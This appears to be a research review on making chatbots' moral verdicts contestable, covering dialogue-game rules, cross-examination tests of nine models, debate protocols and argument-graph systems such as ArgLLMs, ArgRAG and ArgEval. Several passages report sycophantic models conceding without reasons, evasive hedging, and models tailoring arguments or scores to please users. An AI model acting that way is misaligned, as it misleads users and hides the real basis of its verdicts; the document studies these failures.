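### Maya's dispute, move by move

The exchange below uses the moves in the table and two further rules. The first is that each party must keep its commitments consistent, which *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) discusses as an optional rule. The second is that a party may withdraw a claim that nobody has challenged, as Walton and Krabbe allow. In the table, "a" is the fact that Maya promised, "b" is the claim that the wife would take on the debt unknowingly, "c" is the claim that her husband will tell her first, "d" is his refusal and the conclusion that he won't tell her, and "e" is the claims that the verdict is wrong and that the user's friends agree.

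| Move | Model's commitments | User's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model claims that Maya should keep the secret | keep | none |
| 2. User asks why | keep | none |
| 3. Model gives a reason: she promised | keep, a | none |
| 4. User gives a counterargument: she should tell, because of the debt | keep, a | tell, b |
| 5. Model answers that the brother will tell his wife before she signs | keep, a, c | tell, b |
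| 6. User says, "I feel you are wrong and my friends agree" | keep, a, c | tell, b, e |
| 7. Model asks why the verdict is wrong | keep, a, c | tell, b, e |
| 8. User gives a reason: he has now said he will not tell her | keep, a, c | tell, b, e, d |
| 9. Model withdraws c | keep, a | tell, b, e, d |
| 10. Model concedes d | keep, a, d | tell, b, e, d |
| 11. Model withdraws "keep the secret" | a, d | tell, b, e, d |

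At move 6, the user adds two claims to their own commitments and none to the model's. The model has nothing to withdraw, but it can respond to reply e by asking why the verdict is wrong. The user then has to give a reason or drop the claim.

Suppose the user had answered the question with "because my friends agree". In Walton and Krabbe's system, anyone who gives an incomplete argument is also committed to its unstated premise, which here is that if the friends agree, the verdict is wrong. The model can accept that the friends agree and ask the user to defend that premise. The user might then explain what the friends know, or give up the point.

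At move 8, the model could ask how the user knows, or argue that the brother has said such things before and relented. If it has no grounds for either reply, it has to concede d. It then has to withdraw c, because it can't hold both that the brother will tell his wife and that he won't.

The model's only answer to b was c. Losing c does not by itself refute the verdict, but the model has to withdraw "keep the secret" as its firm answer unless it has a reason to rank the promise above the debt. It remains committed to a, because nobody has denied that Maya promised.

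### Who has to prove what

The user has not shown that Maya should tell. Prakken describes a simple game that makes the difference clear. The players exchange only arguments. A proponent puts forward an argument and an opponent attacks it. The opponent's arguments need only be as strong as the ones they attack, but the proponent's replies must be stronger than the opponent's arguments, and the proponent may not repeat an argument. If the proponent can always win, the first argument is in the grounded extension.

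A proponent of "keep the secret" starts with argument a. The opponent answers with b, the proponent with c and the opponent with d, which leaves the proponent without a reply. A proponent of "tell" starts with b and loses sooner, because the opponent answers with a and the proponent has nothing stronger. Both lose because each must prove a case and the two duties are equally strong. This matches the earlier calculation, in which only d was in the grounded extension.

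The burden of proof therefore determines what a user has to achieve. A model that issues a verdict should have to defend it, and a user who only doubts the verdict should not have to prove the opposite. If the system kept every verdict until the user had proved a rival one, "keep the secret" would still stand after d. However, a user who claims that Maya should tell must defend that claim too. After move 11, the model may ask why the debt matters more than the promise.

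Prakken's 2005 framework extends this game to full conversations. Every reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. A move is "in" if the other party has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out". Otherwise it is out. The model is ahead whenever its opening claim is in. In Maya's dispute, the user takes the lead at moves 2, 4 and 8, the model retakes it at moves 3 and 5, and reply e has no effect.

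This gives a result even if the user stops replying, as users often do. The verdict stands if the user leaves after move 5, but it has lost its support if the user leaves after move 8, even without a concession from the model.

Prakken proves that the model is ahead exactly when the grounded extension contains an argument for its verdict, counting only arguments whose premises the parties have defended. The proof requires that nobody has surrendered and that the parties have raised every relevant counterargument their statements make possible. Suppose the user mentions the brother's refusal early on, but only as a complaint that he doesn't deserve Maya's loyalty. If nobody later connects the refusal with c, the model stays ahead even though the information that defeats c is already on record. A program that checks each new claim against everything in the stores could catch this. The proof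 also makes an assumption about how arguments are compared, which excludes some systems that compare them by their weakest parts.

### Relevance, stalling and giving in

A user could also prolong the dispute by raising side issues. Under Prakken's stricter rule, an attack is relevant only if it changes whether the opening claim is in or out, and the turn passes as soon as that status changes. This would keep Maya's dispute short, but it would exclude e, and a user who received an error message in reply to "I feel you are wrong" would have good reason to give up. The system would also ignore a second good objection in the same message. A weaker version suits chatbots better because it lets a speaker add further attacks after changing the claim's status in their favour.

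Neither version takes an argument's content into account. Prakken points out that "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could count as relevant because of its place in the exchange. A protocol can require the user to give a reason, but something else has to judge whether the reason is good.

Anyone can also stall by asking "why?" about every premise. Prakken mentions two remedies. The parties can agree at the start on facts that nobody may challenge, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to give a reason for doubt. The second remedy would help Maya's user, who may be unable to prove what the brother said in a private conversation. The model should have to accept the user's report, at least for the sake of argument, unless it can give a reason to doubt it.

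The opposite problem, conceding without hearing a reason, is more serious for a sycophantic model. Krabbe describes a dialogue in which Peter says the fine skating weather is holding, Olga asks why, and Peter answers, "Well, maybe not." Krabbe counts this as a successful discussion, since the two now agree and nobody has broken a rule. A model could likewise withdraw "keep the secret" at move 7 without having heard a reason. Prakken treats avoiding unnecessary surrenders as a matter of playing well, which the rules do not enforce.

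A protocol for contestation should make it a rule. Researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool have designed protocols that restrict what a party may accept. A "credulous" party may accept any claim for which it can construct an argument. A "cautious" party may do so only if it has no stronger counterargument, and a "sceptical" party only if the argument is in the grounded extension. These tests use each party's private beliefs, so outsiders can't check whether a party has followed the rules. The system could instead apply the sceptical test to the shared argument graph. It would then block any withdrawal at move 7 and permit the withdrawal of c after move 8, and the user could verify both decisions.

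The rules should also adopt Krabbe's proposal that someone who withdraws a premise loses the whole argument that depended on it, including any reasons given for that premise. Otherwise the model could withdraw c and still cite the brother's earlier assurance as a reason.

### Cross-examining models about their verdicts

The test that Henselmans and colleagues published in September 2026 is a simpler exchange, in which one side only asks critical questions and the other only answers. It has four phases:

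1. The model under test reads a dilemma and gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers keep both the reasoning that came before the verdict and the justification that the model presents to the reader.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main argumentation scheme in each text and adapts the scheme's critical questions to the people and stakes in the dilemma, without adding facts.
3. The model answers the questions, producing one defence of its reasoning and another of its justification.
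4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently score each answer and then the defence as a whole. They mark the claims for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, and the model's position for stability.

The 200 dilemmas came from the most ambiguous part of MoralChoice, a benchmark of moral scenarios. The researchers couldn't read GPT-5.4's encrypted reasoning, so they tested only its justifications. The nine models produced 3,389 usable defences, and two judges scored each one, giving 6,778 results. A defence failed if it received the lowest mark on any measure other than stability. The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people decided the other cases.

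| Model | Failure rate | Average score (0 to 1) | Stability (0 to 1) | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.90 | unknown |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.79 | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.75 | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 77.0% |
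| Mistral Large | 12.8% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.79 | 0.53 | 62.5% |

The failure rates exaggerate the differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed more than ten times as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro but had the same average score. Claude's claims were nearly always acceptable and relevant, and it failed mostly because the judges found its defence as a whole insufficient. Claude was also one of the judges, but GPT-5.4 failed it for insufficiency about as often as Claude failed itself. Some of Llama's failures may be artefacts, because it often ignored the required answer format and the judges then scored the wrong text.

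Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more hedging. Words such as "might" and "perhaps" made up 1.34% of the words in defences with poorly supported answers and 0.88% in the rest. Only 2.1% of the scored results showed the model contradicting itself or abandoning its original argument, and even the least stable model did so in only 9.3%.

Models' later justifications did not match their reasoning in 20.5% to 42% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Argument from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. A user who sees only the justification may therefore argue only about consequences when the model had mainly weighed values.

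The reasoning was also slightly easier to defend than the justification. This could be an artefact, because models had both texts when defending their reasoning but only the justification when defending their justification.

### When conceding counts as losing

Henselmans and colleagues don't count changes of position as failures, but their scoring still favors models that stand firm. A model that qualifies its position after the questions gets lower marks for sufficiency, whether or not it was right to do so, because its original justification no longer supports the conclusion as firmly.

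A judge might ask what would follow if Maya's brother changed his mind. The sensible reply "then the case for silence would be much weaker" lowers the model's score, but an evasive reply such as "many considerations might be relevant" may lower it in much the same way. Henselmans and colleagues looked for concessions by searching the defences for phrases such as "you're right", but 96.7% contained none, so the search was inconclusive. Claude's high failure rate could therefore reflect evasiveness, a greater willingness to admit real weaknesses, or both.

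The design gives some reason to expect the model to hold its position, because the judge may not add facts and so can never send the equivalent of d. But the judge's questions can still draw the model's attention to something it had neglected. A test of contestability would also need to introduce new facts and check that the model changes its position when they defeat its argument.

Research on debate between AI systems has a similar bias. Two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Under the instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters are "not allowed to concede or abandon" their assigned statement. Henselmans and colleagues note that many experiments have to assign one debater a wrong answer, which makes that debater more likely to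 concede. They add that an earlier study by Khan and colleagues treated such concessions as noise. Debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025).

The ban on conceding makes sense in a debate because the judge, who makes the decision, needs to hear the best case for each side. When a user disputes a chatbot's verdict, the model is usually both advocate and judge, so if it may not concede, nobody can correct the verdict. A developer could separate the roles by having one model defend the original verdict while another judges both sides together. Judging both sides together also makes most models harder to sway. The judge should be free to reject both positions, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where the judge can find both debaters correct,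 both incorrect, or only one correct. After d, a judge in Maya's case could find that neither side had proved its answer.

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran a protocol like Prakken's with real participants. Thirteen students and nine setups built from three language models held 192 debates about British politics, with each debater assigned a left-wing or right-wing position. A program classified every sentence as a move and updated the commitment stores. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. If neither happened, the debate was a draw.

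Crowdworkers who read extracts found all nine model setups more persuasive than any of the students. In the ranking based on who won the debates, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models sounded better than they argued. But each model decided for itself whether it had conceded, so the ranking also reflects how readily each one conceded. A debater who never conceded could do no worse than draw, however bad their arguments. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a neutral adjudicator.

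Commitment stores help distinguish a concession from an evasion. At moves 9 and 10, the model removes c and accepts d, and the record shows which argument prompted the change. If the model had said only that the situation was complex, it would still be committed to c, and d would still be unanswered. A program can detect that difference without knowing the right verdict, but it can't tell whether a model that gives up "keep the secret" because of b has weighed the promise properly, since that depends on how much promises matter.

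Henselmans and colleagues suggest letting the people affected by a decision make that judgment, by accepting or rejecting the model's justification. This might work for a refused loan, where the applicant is in the conversation. In Maya's case, the wife has the most at stake, and nobody can ask her without revealing the secret.

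## Working systems that join language models to argument graphs

Several research groups have built systems in which a language model supplies the arguments and a fixed rule computes the answer. Most of these rules use numerical strengths, although *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses Dung's grounded semantics. The main tests cover factual claims and medical decisions, where researchers can check the answers. Nobody has published a test on a dispute like Maya's, so it is unclear how much of the systems' success would carry over to one.

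### Arguments from the model's own knowledge

ArgLLMs, the system from Freedman and colleagues, takes a claim and returns "true" or "false" along with the graph behind the answer. It has three steps:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, unless it finds no convincing argument on that side. In a larger version, it then does the same for each of those two arguments.
2. The model rates each argument from 0% to 100%, and these ratings become the base scores. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own rating of it.
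3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

A user can challenge the answer by changing a score or adding an argument.

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The table shows accuracy averaged across the seven models.

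| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Ask for a confidence rating | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Small graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Large graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 67% | 61% | 56% |
| Small graph, claim starts at the model's rating | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| Large graph, claim starts at the model's rating | 73% | 65% | 58% |

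The graphs were competitive only when the claim started at the model's own rating, and that rating was about as accurate without any arguments. Accuracy was lower when the claim started at a neutral value and the arguments alone determined the answer. The pattern was the same for the larger GPT-4o, which was run only on the medical test. It scored 85% when asked directly, 83% with the best graph, and 74% or 76% from a neutral start.

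One of the paper's examples shows how much the starting score can matter. When asked directly, the model Mixtral rejected the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. As part of an ArgLLM, it scored a supporting argument at 0.85 and an attacking one at 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, these scores imply a starting score of about 0.71, since 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.15 ≈ 0.75, so the system would have called the claim true without either argument.

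The neutral version shows every reason but gives worse answers. It still seems better for moral verdicts, because their accuracy hasn't been measured and users can't rebut a starting score given without reasons. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones would probably write better arguments, but they would also give better direct answers.

### Arguments from retrieved documents

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) takes its arguments from documents. Many chatbots search for relevant passages and add them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. ArgRAG retrieves five or ten passages and treats each as an argument. The model labels each passage as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim, and the program discards the irrelevant ones. The model then identifies which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. The claim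 and the passages all start with a strength of 0.5, and the quadratic energy rule computes their final strengths. Users can change a passage's score or label.

With GPT-4.1-mini and ten retrieved passages, ArgRAG judged 89.8% of public health claims correctly. The model alone scored 83.8%, and adding the passages to its prompt lowered this to 67.0%. On claims by US presidential candidates, where the evidence came from Reddit and was often misleading, ArgRAG scored 80.4%, the model alone 72.5%, and the model with the passages in its prompt 71.6%. Since adding the passages to the prompt made the model less accurate, ArgRAG's advantage lies mainly in handling conflicting documents. With two older models, its lead over the model alone on health claims was only one or two percentage points.

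Two features would suit moral disputes. Passages can attack each other, as a and b do, although the contestability guarantees for trees don't apply when they do. The model also doesn't set any scores, so it can't adjust them in a user's favour.

But equal scores favor keeping the secret in Maya's case. If the promise, b, c and d all start at 0.5, the quadratic energy rule gives "keep the secret" a score of 0.505 before d, the brother's refusal, is added and 0.502 after. The refusal can't overturn the verdict because c keeps some of its strength, which leaves b weaker than the promise. Retrieval wouldn't help much either, since no document records what the brother said this morning.

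### Arguments from written policy

ArgLLMs and ArgRAG build a new graph for each claim, so a correction to one graph doesn't affect the next. ArgEval, the medical system from Dejl and colleagues, builds general graphs in advance and reuses them:

1. A model reads policy documents, such as clinical guidelines, and lists the available options.
2. For each option, it writes and scores arguments for and against, and states the conditions under which each argument applies.
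3. When a case arrives, a model extracts the relevant facts. A program deletes every argument whose conditions the case doesn't meet, along with any arguments that depend on it.
4. DF-QuAD scores each option using the arguments that remain.

In one example, an 85-year-old man has glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The general graph for surgery has two supporting arguments, both scored at 0.8, that apply only if surgeons can remove the tumour safely. In this case surgeons can't, so the program deletes both. Two attacking arguments remain. One, scored at 0.88, is that doctors should perform a biopsy instead when the tumour's location makes surgery unsafe. The other, scored at 0.7, is that trials have found no survival benefit from surgery in elderly patients. Together they have a strength of 1 − 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.964, so surgery scores 0.5 − 0.5 ×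 0.964 = 0.018.

Users can contest the list of options, the general graphs, the facts extracted for a case, and the definitions of those facts.

A developer could adapt this to Maya's case by replacing the guidelines with published moral principles. One fact to extract might be whether the affected person will learn the secret in time. Reply d would change that fact from true to false, and the program would delete c. With the base scores used earlier, "keep the secret" would fall from 0.73 to 0.45. Reply e would change nothing because it supplies none of the listed facts. However, a good objection that the developer hadn't foreseen might also match none of them, and someone would have to extend the list before it could count.

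### The glioblastoma test

Dejl and colleagues built their graphs from four clinical guidelines. They wrote 360 short patient descriptions covering every combination of five characteristics, and scored nine treatments for each patient. They labelled the resulting 3,240 patient-treatment pairs "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended" using rules reviewed by an oncologist. They compared ArgEval with the same models used alone and with a version of ArgLLMs adapted to the task. The last column shows how many million tokens (word fragments) the models read and wrote.

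| Model | Method | Labels matched | Tokens read / written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Model alone | 86.30% | 17.8 / 5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Adapted ArgLLMs, best version | 86.17% | 79.0 / 21.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | ArgEval, best version | 88.18% | 2.7 / 1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | ArgEval, worst version | 62.84% | 2.4 / 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Model alone | 87.75% | 17.0 / 6.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adapted ArgLLMs, best version | 86.76% | 80.4 / 19.9 |
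| gpt-oss-20b | ArgEval, best version | 84.85% | 4.0 / 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | ArgEval, worst version | 44.32% | 1.2 / 0.7 |

Once the graphs exist, ArgEval takes little compute because it needs a model only to extract the facts of each case. Only two of its 16 versions were more accurate than the same model used alone. The settings that produced the highest accuracy, 88.18% with Qwen3-30B, produced 70.06% with gpt-oss-20b, and a developer couldn't have known which settings to choose without already having the correct answers. Dejl and colleagues suggest that the results vary so much because a flaw in a general graph affects every case.

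The matching rule was also lenient. Scores from 0.5 to 1 matched "recommended", scores from 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe recommended", and scores from 0 to 0.5 matched "not recommended". If the end points count, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. A separate measure of how well each method ranked the treatments guards against this, and the best version scored 0.977 out of 1 on it, compared with 0.953 for Qwen3-30B alone.

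Starting each option at the model's own rating always reduced the share of labels matched, the opposite of its effect in ArgLLMs. Dejl and colleagues think this is because a treatment that is good in general can be wrong for a particular patient. The same problem could arise with promises, since keeping one is usually right but can be wrong in a particular case. The lenient rule may also have contributed, because an option that starts at 0.5 and has no applicable arguments stays at 0.5.

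### One correction applied to every case

Dejl and colleagues tested whether a correction carries over by correcting the advice that a moderately accurate version of ArgEval gave for one patient, the 85-year-old. That version had rightly ranked a shorter course of radiotherapy first. But it had scored surgery and a longer course at 0.51 each, above a suitable drug, although neither suited him.

For surgery, they clarified the definitions of two facts so that a tumour in the thalamus would count as unsafe to remove, and the score fell from 0.51 to 0.02. For the longer course of radiotherapy, they changed six base scores. They lowered the four supporting arguments, which had scored between 0.87 and 0.93, to 0.75 each, and raised the two attacking arguments from 0.85 and 0.80 to 0.97 and 0.90. By DF-QuAD's arithmetic, this lowered the option's score from 0.515 to 0.4995, just below the threshold.

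| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched for this patient | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Labels matched for all patients | 80.09% | 87.84% |
| Ranking quality for all patients (0 to 1) | 0.9654 | 0.9775 |

After the two corrections, the system matched about 250 more labels across the whole set, which brought it level with the same model used alone. This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to other cases, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the right answers and the patients resembled each other. A third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so a clearer definition was bound to help with many of them. Dejl and colleagues don't report how much each correction contributed.

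The corrections would also fare very differently in a moral dispute. The change to the definitions rests on a medical reason that another doctor can check, while the new radiotherapy scores were chosen to produce an answer already known to be right. Without a known right answer, adjusting six scores until Maya's verdict flips would be rationalisation. ArgEval would also apply the adjusted scores to everyone else's promises, so it matters a great deal who may authorise a lasting correction.

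### How far the graph explains the verdict

Freedman and colleagues describe their graphs as faithful explanations because a fixed rule computes the answer from the arguments and scores. They contrast this with step-by-step reasoning, where the model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Dejl and colleagues call such graphs "faithful by construction".

If the graph shows that c weakened b, then c did weaken b in the calculation, and anyone can recompute the verdict without c. But the graph doesn't explain why the model wrote those arguments or scored b at 0.7. If a sycophantic model chose them to suit the user, the graph would leave out the real cause of the verdict.

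This matters in practice because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found unstable moral verdicts mostly in borderline cases, where a slightly different base score can also reverse a graph's verdict. ArgRAG also leaves no graph to inspect if the model labels every passage irrelevant, because the system then falls back on the model's direct answer.

ArgEval is better protected because the model writes and scores the general arguments before any user appears, so it can't tailor them to what a particular user wants to hear. It could still distort the facts it extracts, though. For ArgLLMs, a developer could generate the graph several times with the dilemma worded differently and show users how much the scores vary. If b ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, a user has good reason to distrust a verdict that depends on b being 0.7.

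Users can make many corrections with a graph that is faithful only to the calculation. For example, they can show that c is false without knowing why the model included it. But a user who suspects that the model biased the scores against them needs more than their own graph, such as the scores the model gave the same arguments for other people.

### Tests on moral questions

Among systems that have judged real moral disputes, the one in *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to joining a language model to an argument graph, but it doesn't include attacks between arguments. The study used 600 contentious posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 read each comment, recorded whether it implied that the poster had caused harm, intended harm, shown empathy or apologised, and rated the quality of its reasoning. A solver then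 found the answers on these four points that conflicted least with the comments, giving more weight to well-reasoned comments, and a fixed table converted the answers into a verdict.

The system's verdicts differed from the forum's in 62% of cases, and human reviewers agreed with the system 86% of the time. The 62% figure is less surprising given that the researchers chose posts that had divided commenters and that the forum's verdict follows the top-rated comment.

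No rule links the four questions during solving, so the result is the same as a weighted vote on each one. Many poor comments can therefore still outweigh a well-reasoned one. In the paper's example, an expert's comment with a weight of 50 opposes ten poor comments with a weight of 5 each. Munir and colleagues expect the expert to win, but the two sides tie, and an eleventh poor comment would defeat the expert. If enough friends joined in, Maya's user could win such a vote by sending e repeatedly.

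*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) proposes a design that would exclude e. It follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an action is permissible if one could justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only people affected by the action may object, each on their own behalf and for reasons that anyone in their position would share. The number of objections doesn't matter. The wife could object to signing in ignorance, and the brother to a breach of confidence, but the user's friends could not object, because the action doesn't affect them.

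The framework by Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expresses objections in ASPIC+ and leaves out any value that matters too little to the person concerned. They recommend treating the facts as beyond dispute, to keep moral reasoning separate from factual reasoning. A system built this way would need another procedure for handling disputed facts. So far they have illustrated the framework with one household example and haven't tested it on real disputes.

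Other work on moral questions relies on models' judgments without a fixed rule for combining arguments. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a separate model scores each challenge and reply for logic and ethics. It isn't shown the characters assigned to the debaters, which should help it focus on the arguments, but users would have to trust its scores. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) has models discuss everyday dilemmas for up to four rounds and stops as soon as their verdicts agree, even if a model has merely given in. *Consistency Is Not Validity* uses a logic solver, but only to check that each training dilemma forces a choice between two duties.

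### Tests with ordinary users

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public website that runs ArgLLMs on yes-or-no questions and lets users contest the argument graph. Users can move a slider to change an argument's base score, add an argument, or upload a document. They can also type an objection into a chat, and the system can turn it into an attacking or supporting argument. The website limits graphs to two layers of arguments below the claim to avoid overwhelming users.

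Someone who wants Maya to tell could simply drag the promise's slider from 0.6 to 0.1, whereas the chat at least requires some words.

The website's creators report no user study. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations of ArgLLMs, and user studies of ArgEval were also left for later. In the study by Robinson and colleagues, students debated models to defend assigned political positions, not to correct advice about their own lives. It is therefore still unknown whether ordinary people can find the faulty entry in a graph, or whether they would rather argue with the chatbot.

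In a useful and fairly simple first experiment, volunteers would dispute the same moral verdicts with an ordinary chatbot and with a system that uses a graph. Some volunteers would receive a relevant new fact, like d, and others only the opinions of friends, like e. If the graph helps, the graph-based system should reconsider at least as often as the chatbot when volunteers supply the fact, and give way less often when they supply only opinions. The researchers should also record how many volunteers give up before getting an answer, because a system can appear resistant to pressure when people just find it too tiresome to challenge.

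## How a bad argument can still win

A procedure that responds only to arguments favours whoever argues best, who may be wrong. A user can overwhelm one good reason with many weak ones. The model argues fluently for almost anything, including whatever the user already believes, and it may talk a user out of a sound objection.

### Many small reasons

Suppose a user gives five reasons for telling the wife: Maya would sleep better, her brother might be relieved, the news will probably get out anyway, family dinners would be less awkward, and the wife may be annoyed if she learns later that Maya knew. The reasons are distinct and may all be true, but none matters much, so the system gives each a base score of 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the promise is the only argument on the other side, with a base score of 0.6, and that the root, "keep the secret", starts at 0.5.

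Under DF-QuAD, one such reason leaves the root at 0.70. Five combine to 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672, which outweighs the promise and lowers the root to 0.464. Twenty would combine to 0.988, close to the maximum of 1. The table compares DF-QuAD with quadratic energy, which adds strengths, and with a rule that counts only the strongest argument on each side.

| Weak reasons for telling | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Strongest only |
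|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.569 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.481 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.464 | 0.431 | 0.700 |

DF-QuAD combines the strengths of arguments as if they were the probabilities of independent events. If five unrelated objections each have a 20% chance of being right, and any one of them would be fatal, there is a 67% chance that the verdict should be overturned. This method makes sense when arguments are weak because their facts are doubtful. But the five reasons for telling are weak because they are unimportant, and it isn't obvious that any number of them should outweigh a promise.

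*ARGORA* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model experts discuss a question. Such discussions often produce paraphrases that push argument strengths towards their limit, so the system discards arguments that are too similar to existing ones.

Discarding one of two similar arguments is too blunt when they overlap only in part. *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from an online debate about immortality. One person argued that nobody has lived to 150, so we shouldn't expect to without dramatic medical discoveries. Another argued that everyone in history has died, so the possibility of immortality keeps shrinking. Someone replied that a possibility approaching zero still isn't zero. This reply answers the second argument but not the first, and merging the two would make it count against both.

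Their alternative counts only what each attacker adds to the others. In *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, Amgoud and David (2021) propose reducing the attackers' strengths where they overlap, combining the reduced strengths, and applying the result to the target. If four of the five reasons half-repeated the fifth, a program might cut each of those four from 0.2 to 0.1. Under DF-QuAD, the five would then combine to 0.475, and the verdict would still stand, with a strength of 0.56.

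Under two of the three methods that Amgoud and colleagues propose, adding a weak paraphrase of a strong objection can weaken the original. A model could then weaken d by recording a vague version of it alongside. All three methods also need a reliable measure of similarity, and models judge the similarity of arguments poorly. The usual automatic measure compares numerical representations of sentences. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* applies it to moral criteria and warns that two criteria can score above the similarity threshold but differ in detail, or score below it but express the same concern.

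Counting only the strongest argument on each side helps even when the reasons really are different, like the five above, where even a perfect measure wouldn't. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) gives the formula, which subtracts the strongest attacker's strength from the strongest supporter's. The formula makes no difference to Maya's original tree, where no argument has more than one attacker or one supporter, so d still overturns the verdict. The approach also works better when arguments attack each other. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (2018) proves that no well-behaved rule based on adding strengths settles on an answer for every graph, whereas three strongest-only rules do.

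The drawback is that separate reasons no longer add up. If the wife had two serious and separate reasons to want to know, each scoring 0.5, DF-QuAD would score "keep the secret" at 0.425, but the strongest-only rule would leave it at 0.55.

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that shrinks the difference between the two sides when both have a lot of support. With five weak reasons, it gives the root a score of 0.488 or 0.495, depending on the version, compared with 0.431 under ordinary quadratic energy. The verdict still falls because the correction shrinks the difference but never reverses it.

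A bad argument can still win through repetition if a language model weighs the arguments. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that models favour claims they see repeated, and that telling them to assess the sources' credibility reduces this bias but does not remove it.

The best safeguard is probably to calculate the verdict with DF-QuAD and again with only the strongest arguments, and to give a firm answer only when the two verdicts agree. Here they disagree, so the system would report that the case for telling depends on the number of small reasons, and prompt the user to choose the most important one. The evidence for this safeguard comes from arithmetic rather than experiments with users.

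### A confident style

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, which Marius De Kuthy Meurers, Aaron Parisi and Bernd Bohnet of Google DeepMind published in October 2026, tests whether training a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well improves its verdicts. A larger model extracted 185 dilemmas from four classic novels, and a logic solver kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Maya's case would pass this check only after d. Before d, the brother could still tell the wife the news himself in time, so Maya would not have to break her word.

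The small model argued each dilemma from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers each time. It then judged its own answers in a tournament, comparing every pair in both orders. Winning answers earned a reward, and a pair counted as a tie if the winner changed with the order. The judging was reasonable, since on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, the untrained model picked the one that people preferred 78.5% of the time, leaving out pairs where its choice was inconsistent.

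After training, the model used "must" and "should" more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. Its results on other tests were mixed:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flipped when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
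| Model chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. Swapping the options tests only whether their order affects the verdict. A model that always sides with the narrator can pass this test, because the narrator is the same in both orders. The tournament also never penalised an answer for starting from a slanted premise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt. The solver couldn't correct this, since it checked only whether two duties clashed, not which mattered more.

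These results come from one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. Two variants of the training showed the same pattern, so chance is a less likely explanation. A larger model might learn less about style and more about substance. A 31-billion-parameter judge failed to reach a consistent preference on 10.7% of pairs, compared with 33.5% for the small model. The researchers never trained a model against the larger judge, so the problem may come partly from having a model judge its own output.

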